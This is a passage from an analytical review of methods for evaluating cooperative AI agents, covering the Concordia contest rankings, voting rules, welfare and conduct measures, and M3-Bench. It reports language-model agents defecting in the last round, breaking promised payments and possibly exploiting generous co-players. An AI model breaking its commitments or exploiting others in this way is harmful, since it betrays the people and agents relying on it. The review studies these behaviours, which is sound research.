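The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, and the Elo table both show 15 submissions beating the best baseline. But when Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each scenario, only five agents were clearly better than the rational agent. Most were about as good or clearly worse. The Elo table has no margins of error, so it doesn't show which of the 15 leads are real.

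These results also come from a small model from 2024. Smith and colleagues say that it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and that several contestants' agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. The results are therefore better evidence about ranking methods and scaffolding for weak models than about what current systems can do.

### The leader's fall in cross-play

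MegaMind came last in the cross-play round. The winner was cgcal, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, which had been fourth. Since ratings from different pools have no common zero, the best way to compare the two stages is to look at each finalist's lead over the rational agent, which took part in both:

| | First-stage Elo | Cross-play Elo | First-stage lead over baseline | Cross-play lead over baseline |
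|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cgcal** | 1564 | 1561 | 87 | 102 |
| **fluffyagent** | 1577 | 1538 | 100 | 79 |
| **Loss-aversion agent** | 1562 | 1533 | 85 | 74 |
| **super_agent** | 1566 | 1476 | 89 | 17 |
| **Rational agent** | 1477 | 1459 | 0 | 0 |
| **MegaMind** | 1588 | 1433 | 111 | −26 |

Three finalists kept most of their lead or increased it, while the other two lost nearly all of theirs or fell behind. Chance may account for some of this, especially MegaMind's small deficit in cross-play, since an agent 26 points behind has an expected score of 46%. A swing of 137 points is larger, but there are no margins of error to test it against.

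If the swing is real, MegaMind's success depended on its co-players. In the first stage, it played with fixed bots that represented patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. In cross-play, it played with agents that had done well with those bots. An evaluation that ended after the first stage would have given MegaMind first prize, although it did worse than the baseline among capable co-players.

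The fall doesn't show that MegaMind exploited anyone. Its designers built it to counter opponents by choosing among several "expert" personalities, aiming to maximise both immediate reward and long-term performance. It might have exploited generous bots and then failed against tougher bargainers. But it might equally have cooperated well with the bots and then been exploited by the finalists because it was too generous. It could also have misread unfamiliar co-players and failed to reach agreements. Any of these would produce high returns in the first stage and low returns in cross-play.

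Telling the two accounts apart would require the co-players' returns. The exploitation account would gain support if the bots earned less with MegaMind than with cgcal in the same scenarios, and the second account would gain support if the other finalists earned unusually high returns with MegaMind. Smith and colleagues publish neither comparison.

In the 2024 Concordia contest, agents with higher returns reportedly also tended to get better ratings from a language model for traits such as fairness and empathy. This is some evidence that exploitation was not the usual way to succeed. It is weak evidence about any one agent, though, because an agent playing a merchant can sound fair while charging too much.

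### Treating scenarios as voters

Besides using Elo, Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by *voting as evaluation*, which treats each scenario as a voter. Each scenario's ballot ranks the agents by their average score, and a voting rule combines the ballots. Since the ballots contain only rankings, scores from different scenarios don't need to be on a common scale.

Most of the rules start by comparing the agents in pairs. One agent beats another if it ranks higher on a majority of ballots, and its *margin* is the number of ballots that place it higher minus the number that place it lower. An agent that beats every other in this way is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Smith and colleagues used three rules, all of which put a Condorcet winner first:

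- *Copeland's method* gives an agent one point for each other agent it beats and half a point for each tie.
- *Ranked pairs* goes through the pairwise victories from the largest margin to the smallest. It keeps each victory unless that would create a cycle with those it has already kept. The victories it keeps determine the order.
- *Iterative maximal lotteries* works like Nash averaging, with margins in place of log-odds. The agents to which the equilibrium gives some probability form the top group. The rule then removes them and repeats the calculation for the rest.

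Entering copies of an agent does not distort the results under ranked pairs or iterative maximal lotteries. Under Copeland's method, however, an agent gains extra points if someone enters copies of an agent it beats.

Elo can disagree with all three, even with only three agents. Suppose three scenarios rank the agents A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three ballots to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C on all five ballots.

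| | Pairwise comparisons won | Elo rating | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 of 10 | 1554 | 2 |
| **B** | 7 of 10 | 1607 | 1 |
| **C** | 2 of 10 | 1339 | 0 |

Elo ratings fitted to all the comparisons depend on each agent's total wins, so B's perfect record against C puts it first. The ratings predict that B will beat A 58% of the time, although A did better than B in 60% of the scenarios. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between A and B has reason to prefer A, but B is never last and might be the safer choice for an unknown scenario.

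When the majorities form a cycle, the voting rules also disagree with one another. Suppose that of nine scenarios, four rank the agents A > B > C, three rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

Under Copeland's method, all three tie with one point each. Ranked pairs keeps B's victory over C and A's victory over B, then drops C's narrow victory over A, so the order is A, B, C. Under iterative maximal lotteries, the three agents form a single group. In a three-agent cycle, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 5/9, C 3/9 and B 1/9. Elo rates A and B equally, with ten wins each, and C lower, with seven.

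### How the rules reordered the contest

These are the published first-stage rankings of eight leading agents. The last column uses an experimental method called *evaluation without aggregation*, which applies maximal lotteries to the separate runs of each scenario instead of averaging them first.

| | Elo | Iterative maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Without aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
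| **MegaMind** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| **fluffyagent** | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **super_agent** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| **cgcal** | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| **Loss-aversion agent** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| **best_option_agent** | 6 | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 |
| **v2v_agent** | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
| **synthetic_tom** | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= |

These differences could have changed the result of the contest, because only the top five agents advanced to cross-play. v2v_agent would have replaced super_agent under Copeland's method and the loss-aversion agent under iterative maximal lotteries. Under the last two methods, cgcal, which won the cross-play round, would not have qualified for it.

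The scores for iterative maximal lotteries also show a cycle. MegaMind has 18.00, followed by super_agent with 17.43, v2v_agent with 17.31 and cgcal with 17.25. The whole number appears to give the level, counted from the bottom, and the decimals the probability within a shared level, since the decimals at level 17 add up to 1 apart from rounding. These three agents therefore share second place, and each beats one of the other two and loses to the other. Elo cannot represent such a cycle and rates them 1566, 1553 and 1564.

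The run-by-run method may rank cgcal so low because a few very good runs raised its averages. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has a higher average than one that scores 0.4 every time, but it does worse in two of the three runs. If so, the choice between the two methods depends on whether a user cares more about an agent's average result or its usual one.

#### An error in the ranked-pairs table

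The ranked-pairs column probably does not contain ranked-pairs results for the same ballots as the Copeland scores. MegaMind has a Copeland score of 25, which means it beat all 25 other agents. Ranked pairs must then place it alone in first, because an agent that beats every other agent cannot be part of a cycle. But the published table shows it tied with super_agent at 23 points.

The scores in that table also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores always do because each pair contributes one point in total. The ranked-pairs scores for the six finalists look quite different: 125, 90, 44, 15, 11 and 0. The first-stage table may therefore contain Copeland scores from another version of the data. The paper's text describes the same table as the one for evaluation without aggregation, which suggests a mix-up. Cgcal's fall from second by Copeland to eighth by ranked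 pairs is thus poor evidence that the two rules disagree.

The text conflicts with the tables elsewhere too. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents ranked highest under every method, which is true in cross-play but not in the first stage. They write that cgcal was never in the top five in the first stage, but it was fourth by both Elo and iterative maximal lotteries and joint second by Copeland. They call fluffyagent the sole winner without aggregation, but its score of 9.33 seems to place it in a top group of five.

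#### Agreement in cross-play

In cross-play, Elo and the three voting rules all put cgcal first, fluffyagent second and the loss-aversion agent third. The Copeland scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each finalist beat every finalist below it, with no cycles or ties. The three voting rules must give the same order in that case, so their agreement adds little information.

The voting rules rank MegaMind fourth, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent, while Elo ranks it last. If all the methods used the same games, the explanation is probably the same as in the three-agent example. MegaMind could have narrowly beaten the two agents below it in the voting ranking but lost heavily to the three above it, which would leave it with the lowest total. The statement that MegaMind fell below the baseline is true of its Elo rating but not of its majority record against the baseline.

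### Ranking agents on a limited budget

Contests like this one are expensive because every scenario and run requires many calls to a language model. A good ranking method should therefore get close to the right order with few samples. Lanctot and colleagues compare how well different methods do this. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent on the task, and updates its ranking.

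They measure the error against a known true ranking. For an evaluator who cares about the best k of m agents, the error is

α × (share of the true top k that the method misses) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs within the true top k that it puts in the wrong order), where α = (m − k)/(m − 1).

For a contest with 26 agents and five places in the final, the error gives a weight (α) of 0.84 to choosing the right finalists and 0.16 to ordering them. A ranking that includes four of the right five and puts one of the ten pairs of finalists in the wrong order has an error of 0.84 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.1, or about 0.18. Lanctot and colleagues average this error over all rounds, which favours methods that improve early.

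One set of tests used artificial tasks, generated by shuffling a true ranking. The probability of each task ranking was proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the true ranking. At φ = 0, every task has the true ranking, and at φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely. Other tests used real scores from agents that play Atari games.

Elo reduced the error reliably despite its theoretical faults. A newer method, *Soft Condorcet Optimization*, did about as well on the artificial data and significantly better on the Atari data. It minimizes a smooth approximation to the number of times the ratings' order contradicts the ballots on a pair of agents. In the three-agent example above, the order A, B, C contradicts the ballots four times and the order B, A, C five times. At its optimum, the method always puts a Condorcet winner first. Choosing tasks that represented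 the various rankings in proportion also helped when the tasks' rankings differed greatly from the true one.

These findings partly support the organisers' decision to use Elo with only 14 hidden scenarios. They do not fully carry over to mixed-motive games, because a score in these tests depends only on the agent and the task, while in cross-play it also depends on the other agents. MegaMind's results suggest that there may be no single true ranking in cross-play. A method can also rank agents by their returns very efficiently without helping to identify which of them cooperate.

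### What voting rewards

Under voting rules, each scenario counts as one ballot, so an agent can't win by earning an enormous return in a few scenarios and doing badly in the rest, as a team could in the Melting Pot contest. Elo with parallel comparisons has the same effect. But a ballot still ranks agents by their own returns and doesn't measure the harm they do. An exploiter that earns the most in every scenario tops every ballot and wins under every rule described here.

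The ten-round prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Let always defect and tit for tat each play with the same three co-players, and treat each co-player as a voter. The ballots can rank the two agents by their own returns or by the total that each of them and the co-player earn together:

| Co-player | Own return: always defect | Own return: tit for tat | Pair's total: always defect | Pair's total: tit for tat |
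|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 50 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| **Always defect** | 10 | 9 | 20 | 23 |
| **Tit for tat** | 14 | 30 | 23 | 60 |

With only two agents, all the voting rules reduce to a simple majority. If the ballots rank agents by their own return, always defect beats tit for tat by two ballots to one. If they rank agents by the pair's total return, tit for tat wins by three to none. Elo would pick the same winner in each case. Switching from one return to the other reverses the order, whichever method is used.

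The choice of voters also matters, because adding tit for tat co-players would again shift the comparison of agents' own returns in favour of tit for tat. Voting rules that can handle copies of an agent can still be skewed by copies of a scenario. In Concordia, the organisers decided how many of the 14 scenarios came from each substrate, and so how many votes haggling had compared with striking.

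Smith and colleagues' intended score could have supplied ballots of the second kind, with the agents in each scenario ranked by how many players cooperated. That would have required a record of the co-players' actions as well as each agent's earnings.

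## Measuring group welfare, conduct and effects on others

An evaluator with a full record of a match can measure how well the whole group did, how one agent behaved, and how much that agent affected everyone else. None of these measures requires the match to have a winner. But they often give conflicting results, and each can rank a harmful agent above a helpful one.

### Group outcomes

Suppose N players finish a match with returns R₁ to R_N. The Melting Pot example of eight agents and a peaceful bot used three summaries of such returns: the total, the lowest return and Nash welfare. (Nash welfare is given below as the Nth root of the product, which ranks groups of the same size in the same order as the product itself.) Evaluators also use these measures:

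- *Equality* is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient: the sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j, divided by 2N times the total return.

- *Share of the attainable maximum* is the total return divided by the largest total that any group could reach.
- *Sustainability* is the average time step at which players collect their rewards.

Julien Perolat, Joel Leibo and colleagues brought several measures of group outcomes into multi-agent learning in their 2017 paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In their game, Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in a patch that players have picked bare. The researchers tracked total return, equality, sustainability and "peace", the average number of players not knocked out by a beam.

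The measures can rank the same groups in different orders. Here are three possible groups of five in Clean Up:

| Group | Returns | Total | Equality | Lowest | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two full-time cleaners** | 450, 400, 300, 25, 25 | 1,200 | 0.59 | 25 | 128 |
| **One part-time cleaner** | 250, 250, 250, 250, 100 | 1,100 | 0.89 | 100 | 208 |
| **Equal but inefficient** | 120 each | 600 | 1.00 | 120 | 120 |

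Each group comes first on at least one measure.

Three of the measures belong to a single family. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained agents on a formula from economics that combines everyone's returns. With equal weights it is

u = ((R₁^ρ + … + R_N^ρ) / N)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is the average return, which ranks equal-sized groups in the same order as the total. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest return. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in their formula ρ = 1 is the indifferent case.) In the table, the group with one part-time cleaner ranks first for every ρ between about 0.76 and −8.8. Ranking groups by their lowest return is therefore an extreme choice. It puts the equal group first because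 its worst-off member gets 20 points more, although the other four get 130 points less.

Equality has a different weakness. It ignores how much there is to share, so, like a score based on winning margins, it treats mutual defection and mutual cooperation alike. Its scale also depends on the number of players, because the maximum of G is 0.5 with two players and 0.8 with five. The formula can give meaningless values when returns are negative, such as an equality of −0.5 for returns of 10 and −5.

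Sustainability can be high because players are slow to find apples. A player who finds only one apple, at step 900, has a sustainability of 900, while one who picks an apple at every step from 1 to 1,000 has about 500.

Nash welfare requires positive returns, so evaluators have to choose a zero point. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds 5 points to every return in the game Escape Room. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, so that anyone at the door can leave and earn 10. At best, two agents get 10 and three get −1, for a total of 17. If the same three always pull the lever, Nash welfare is 7.0 by the paper's formula. If the agents take turns, each averages 3.4 and Nash welfare is 8.4. Adding 50 points instead of 5 would make the two figures 53.1 and 53.4, so inequality would hardly affect the score.

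The example also shows that it matters whether an evaluator averages before or after computing the measures. Agents that take turns look unequal in every episode, even though their returns even out over many episodes. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before computing the measures, which gives credit for taking turns.

### Results that depend on the measure

Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to take one another's welfare into account without seeing each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used that prediction to estimate how well the others were doing from their observed actions. Agents in the comparison group saw the others' true rewards.

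In Clean Up, the best method depended on the measure. The highest total, 1,530 apples, came from agents that saw the true rewards and received a bonus when the others did well. The richest of the five ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and one of them earned nothing. Nash welfare was only 70, and it was above zero only because the formula adds 1 to each return before multiplying. Agents in another group used estimated rewards and were penalised for being either ahead or behind. Their total was about 12% lower, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and Nash welfare was 270.

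These figures are averages over eight training runs that were not used for tuning, so the contrast is fairly reliable for this version of the game.

High group welfare does not show that agents care about the group, however. In Commons Harvest, the highest Nash welfare came from a control group whose agents used no information about one another. Equality can also come with a lower total return. When Mohamed and colleagues gave the Escape Room agents a running record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the lever work but earned only about a quarter of the best possible total. If five agents divided a quarter of the optimal total equally, each would get 0.85 points. Compared with the optimum under fixed roles, the lowest return would be higher (0.85 versus −1), but Nash welfare would be lower (5.9 versus 7.0).

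*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller game whose maximum attainable score is known exactly. Two language-model agents cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each remaining chip, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. The pair can earn at most 140 points, or 70 each. The players can agree to use their own chips for some of each other's moves, but the agreement is not enforced.

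Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards:

| | Share of maximum | Gini coefficient | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA Maverick** | 0.97 | 0.05 | 13% |
| **Haiku-4.5** | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1% |
| **LLaMA Scout** | 0.84 | 0.15 | 53% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.72 | 0.28 | 23% |
| **Qwen-3-235B** | 0.66 | 0.23 | 39% |
| **Qwen-3-30B** | 0.52 | 0.26 | 94% |

LLaMA Maverick comes close to the best possible result on the first two measures. But Wyse and colleagues also check whether both players finished with more than they could have earned without dealing with each other. No model achieved this on any of the boards where the red player can reach the goal alone and the blue player needs help, which make up half of the total.

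That result looks like a complete failure of cooperation partly because of the definition used. The red player can earn 70 alone. If each player pays for one of the other's moves, both finish on 70. This outcome maximises the total and splits it equally, but it fails the test because red earns no more than it would alone. If blue instead paid for two of red's moves and red paid for one of blue's, red would get 75 and blue 65, which would pass. The test therefore measures whether the stronger player gains from helping. That matters to red's owner, who otherwise has no selfish reason to let it help, but a neutral observer might prefer 70–70.

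Most of the models had only one run per board, and none is from 2026. As the last column of the table shows, LLaMA Scout broke more than half of its promises, yet it reached a higher share of the maximum than GPT-4.1, which broke under a quarter. Models may have missed some payments because they lacked chips, but a group's return is evidently a poor measure of whether its members keep their word.

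### How an agent behaves

Measures of conduct count an agent's actions instead of its points. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, give formulas for most of the common ones. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- *Cooperation rate* is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates.
- *Reciprocity* is the probability that it cooperates after the other player cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after the other defected.
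- *Exploitation rate* counts how often it defects while the other cooperates, here as a share of the rounds in which the other cooperates.
- *Late defection* is the share of the last few rounds in which it defects.

In games where players contribute to a common fund, the *free-riding index* is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's contribution to the group's average contribution.

A small test shows how these measures work. Suppose a scripted co-player defects in rounds 4, 5 and 9 of a ten-round match and cooperates in the others, whatever the agent does. An agent called the "last-round defector" cooperates for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth. The late-defection measure covers the last two rounds.

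| | Cooperation rate | Reciprocity | Exploitation rate | Late defection | Own return | Co-player's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 21 | 36 |
| **Tit for tat** | 70% | 1 | 29% | 50% | 26 | 26 |
| **Last-round defector** | 90% | 0.33 | 14% | 50% | 23 | 33 |
| **Always defect** | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 38 | 3 |

Tit for tat has twice the exploitation rate of the last-round defector and the same rate of late defection. It defects only in response to a defection, but it does so one round later, when the co-player may already be cooperating again. Measured one round at a time, this retaliation counts as exploitation. Xie and colleagues also define an *exploitation gap*, the agent's average payoff minus the co-player's, beyond some allowance for fair differences. Tit for tat has a gap of zero here because both players finish on 26.

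The always-cooperate strategy scores perfectly on every measure of conduct in the table except reciprocity. But always-defect earns more against it than against any other strategy in the table, and total return does not reveal this exploitation, as with the defecting bots in Melting Pot. An exploiter would therefore do very well in a population of agents selected for their cooperation rate.

Reciprocity does distinguish the two, although it gives both always-cooperate and always-defect a score of 0. Measuring it requires a co-player that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, because if the co-player makes the same move every time, there is no data for one of the two probabilities.

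The free-riding index does not detect free-riding when everyone does it equally. In one M3-Bench game, five players each have 10 points and can put any number into a fund, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes all 10 points, each ends with 16. If everyone contributes one point, each ends with 10.6. Every player's index is 0 in both cases because nobody has contributed less than average.

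### Cleaners, eaters and enforcers

Clean Up allows a player to help by doing different jobs, which makes conduct harder to score. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, define a *social contribution index*:

SCI = (E + ε) / (E + A + 2ε).

E is the number of times the agent uses its cleaning beam, A is the number of apples it collects, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. The score is close to 1 for an agent that only cleans and close to 0 for one that only collects apples.

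The index measures the balance between cleaning and eating, not how much an agent helps. An agent that cleans 20 times and eats 5 apples scores 0.8, while one that cleans 200 times and eats 200 apples scores 0.5. The index also counts firing the beam at clean water as a contribution, because E counts actions rather than waste removed.

Gao and Ventresca placed agents in social networks and gave them a bonus when certain neighbours earned rewards. In one set of experiments, agents received this bonus only for neighbours in the same closed group of three. These groups divided the work between cleaners, whose average scores on the index were between 0.983 and 0.999, and harvesters, whose average scores were between 0.007 and 0.166. Agents outside the groups did no cleaning, ate the apples that the cleaners had made possible, and also scored near 0. The index therefore does not distinguish a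 harvester in a group that has divided its work from a free rider.

The same difficulty arises with aggression. In their version of Commons Harvest, a player who fires at another loses 1 point and the target loses 50. In most networks, the agents with the most neighbours to care about fired among the most often and earned the least. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as enforcement, because the shooters gave up reward to protect the orchard from players who were emptying it. In a star-shaped network, the central agent learned to do this in only two of five training runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately, and the group's total was the lowest of any network.

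A count of shots would not distinguish the enforcer from the bully. An evaluator would need to know whom each agent hit and what the target had just been doing.

### M3-Bench and stated reasons

M3-Bench is meant to address the limits of counting actions by also scoring what agents write. It has 24 games at four levels of difficulty, from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to games with hidden roles. Xie and colleagues tested eleven language models, mostly from 2025, with 50 episodes for each pairing and condition. They also paid 50 people to play all 24 games.

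Each player gets three scores from 0 to 100. The behaviour score comes from fixed rules applied to the player's actions and payoffs. The other two come from a language model that reads the short reason the player gives for each move and any messages the player sends.

One episode illustrates the purpose. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, knew the length in advance and could exchange messages. Kimi cooperated nine times and defected in the last round. Its reasons had been changing for some time:

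| Rounds | Concern for mutual benefit | Self-interest | Strength of commitments in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–3** | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| **4–9** | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| **10** | 28 | 94 | 22 |

An evaluator who read only the moves would have seen no warning. Xie and colleagues chose this single episode as an illustration, so it shows that reasons can give advance warning but not how often they do.

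The prompt is also a simpler possible explanation for the self-interest. It tells every model to maximise its own total payoff and to explain why its chosen move does so, and it states the number of rounds. A model following those instructions would defect in the last round. Even a model with a strong preference for cooperation might give a selfish reason because the prompt asked for one. Xie and colleagues treat the reasons as statements that may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

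Their main finding is that models built for extended reasoning give excellent reasons but communicate poorly. On the hardest level, GPT-5 pro scored 92.0 for its reasons and 66.8 for its messages, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94.0 and 58.0. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were strong on all three scores.

They also report that people were more consistent across the three scores than the models. The published averages support this only in part:

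| Hardest level | Behaviour | Reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| **People** | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
| **GPT-5 pro** | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |

People's scores are further apart than those of the two best models, which seems to conflict with the claim that people were far more consistent than GPT-5 pro. The claim could still be right, because Xie and colleagues' formula for consistency uses finer categories and averaging can hide mismatches. The incentives also differed, since people received a flat hourly wage while the models were told to collect as many points as possible.

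Another concern is that Claude Opus 4.5, which scored the reasons and messages, was also one of the eleven models. It got the highest average score for messages on all four levels. It may have deserved those scores. Xie and colleagues report that the judge agreed strongly with three human raters on 200 episodes, that the main findings held when a different model re-scored some of the data, and that the judge did not significantly favour any provider. An independent judge for the whole contest would still have been safer.

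The behaviour score also involves value judgements, even though it uses no judge. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averages six numbers. Cooperation, retaliation, forgiveness and payoff raise a player's score, while late defection and frequent changes of move lower it. I applied this to the scripted match above, using the best possible return, 38, as the reference for payoff. Always cooperate and tit for tat tie at 0.76, the last-round defector gets 0.70 and always defect gets 0.50. Always cooperate gets no credit for retaliation but makes up for it by never changing its move. Only the separate numbers show that tit for tat can defend itself and always cooperate cannot.

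Other games in the set have odder scoring. In an auction where bidders can secretly agree to keep prices low, colluding lowers a player's score, but keeping the collusion going for many rounds raises it. In the game of two friends with different favourite concerts, M3-Bench gives credit for yielding to the other's preference, even though both friends go to different concerts and get nothing if they both yield.

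### Effects on other players

An evaluator cannot tell from a group's total score how much each member contributed. The five-agent group from earlier scored 479 points in total, and that figure is the same whether the evaluator is rating the exploiter, the unconditional cooperator or one of the three tit for tats. When a model plays only copies of itself, the evaluator can at least attribute the total to that model. To estimate one member's effect on a mixed group, the evaluator has to compare the group's result with what would have happened otherwise.

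One way is to replace the agent and see how the other players fare:

effect on others = co-players' total return with the agent − co-players' total return with a reference agent in its place.

Another option is to leave the seat empty, which gives the agent's *marginal contribution*. This can include the agent's own return, but here it does not.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three co-players: always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat. They collect 74 points from their matches with tit for tat, and 19 from their matches with always defect. Whether those figures are good depends on the reference:

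| Reference | Co-players' total with reference | Effect of tit for tat | Effect of always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty seat** | 0 | +74 | +19 |
| **Always defect** | 19 | +55 | 0 |
| **Random moves** | 67 | +7 | −48 |
| **Always cooperate** | 110 | −36 | −91 |

If the reference is an empty seat, a player that always defects counts as beneficial, because every payoff in this game is zero or more and even a match with an exploiter is better than no match. If the reference is instead a player that always cooperates, tit for tat counts as harmful.

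The second result comes entirely from one co-player, always defect, which earns 50 points against always cooperate but only 14 against tit for tat. If the evaluator leaves that co-player out, the other two together earn 60 points when the rated agent plays tit for tat, 60 when it plays always cooperate and 9 when it plays always defect. To measure an effect on others, the evaluator must therefore decide whose returns count, as well as choose a reference. It seems reasonable to leave out a co-player that defects without provocation, but the evaluator would then have to define provocation.

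Removing one agent at a time also fails when agents can substitute for each other. In a volunteer's dilemma from M3-Bench, all five players get 8 points if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer loses 3. Suppose two of them volunteer. Removing either one leaves the other players' scores unchanged, so each volunteer has a marginal contribution of zero, the same as a free rider. Removing both would lower the other three players' combined score by 24 points.

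The Shapley value, a standard tool of game theory, handles this by averaging an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could have joined. Each volunteer then gets credit for 12 of the 24 points, and a free rider gets none. The drawback is that this method requires many matches. With seven players, as in Melting Pot's Clean Up, an evaluator would need results for each of the 128 possible subsets.

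Removing a player to measure its contribution is more natural in teams with a common goal. *Beyond Task Performance* (Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues, 2026) studies boats that clear floating plastic, where fast scouts search for waste and slower boats collect it. A count of collected waste gives the scouts no credit because they never pick any up, and most of the studies the paper reviews measure only final results like this. Removing the scouts would show how much they contribute. In a mixed-motive game, the same test also measures competition, because removing a player who eats apples leaves more for the rest even if that player was fair.

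### When standards of fairness conflict

So far, each example has had one obvious way to cooperate. Often there are several, and the players disagree about which is fair. Julian Stastny and colleagues argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that learning methods which produce cooperation in the usual test games can fail when each player prefers a different cooperative outcome.

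In a simple example, two agents each choose one of two joint plans. The first plan gives 6 points to one agent and 3 to the other, and the second gives each of them 4. If they choose different plans, each gets 1. One agent always insists on the plan with the highest total, and the other on the plan with equal shares.

| Pairing | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Two agents that want the highest total** | 6, 3 | 9 |
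| **Two agents that want equal shares** | 4, 4 | 8 |
| **One of each** | 1, 1 | 2 |

Both agents do very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with each other, each sees the other refuse a fair offer. Together they do worse than two agents with no principles that choose a plan by coin toss and follow it.

We can't use welfare measures to determine which of them is at fault, because each measure is based on its own standard of fairness. Total return and Nash welfare are higher under the first plan, while equality and the lowest return are higher under the second. An evaluator can still check whether an agent keeps the same standard when it switches positions in the game. An agent that argues for the highest total when this gives it 6 points, but for equality when the highest total would give it 3, is only bargaining for a higher return.

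Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one standard of fairness and adapt to their partner's, which increased cooperation in their experiments. But an agent that accepts any sincere standard will also accept one that its partner made up. Stastny and colleagues found that some conflict remains between cooperating with many kinds of partner and being hard to exploit.

### Welfare and resistance to exploitation

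*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, was designed to measure both social welfare and how easily other players can exploit an agent. It presents a variant of the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate, form alliances and capture territory. The variant also gives players points for each year in which they keep fewer armies and fleets than their territory could support. Everyone can therefore gain from disarming, but a country without an army is easy to attack. The language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested reached high social welfare when they played among themselves, but other players could exploit them.

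To see both properties, an evaluator needs two tests. One pairs the agent with copies of itself, and the other with an opponent that does whatever earns the opponent most. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma:

| | Return with a copy | Return against its best exploiter | Exploiter's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 27 | 32 |
| **Always defect** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

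Always cooperate and tit for tat produce the same welfare when each plays copies of itself, so only the second test separates them. Tit for tat does well on both tests, which might suggest that the two aims don't really conflict.

Mistakes bring the conflict back. If one of two tit for tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until the match ends. A more forgiving version lets a defection pass with probability g. After a single mistake, an average of (1 − g)/g retaliations follow, each costing the pair 1 point. Meanwhile, a permanent defector earns 1 + 4g points a round in a long match against the forgiving player:

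| Chance of forgiving | Retaliations after one mistake | Defector's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 9 | 1.4 |
| **33%** | 2 | 2.3 |
| **50%** | 1 | 3.0 |

At 50% forgiveness, a permanent defector earns as much as an honest cooperator. Below 50%, the best level of forgiveness depends on how often players make mistakes and how many players are exploiters.

Enforceable agreements can ease the conflict, because a player who pays first no longer has to trust the other. Wyse and colleagues let their agents negotiate a contract about who would pay for which squares, and the game then made the payments automatically. The average share of the maximum rose from 0.77 to 0.89. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's return rose by 68%, and the stronger player's return did not change significantly.

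The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with the automatic one, but only 46% when a language model had to decide during the game what the players' conversation had committed them to. The agents had agreed to cover about as many squares as before, but they made fewer extra deals to cover the remaining squares, often citing the contract as the reason. A welfare score for these agents therefore partly measures the contract system.

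## Profiles of several abilities instead of one score

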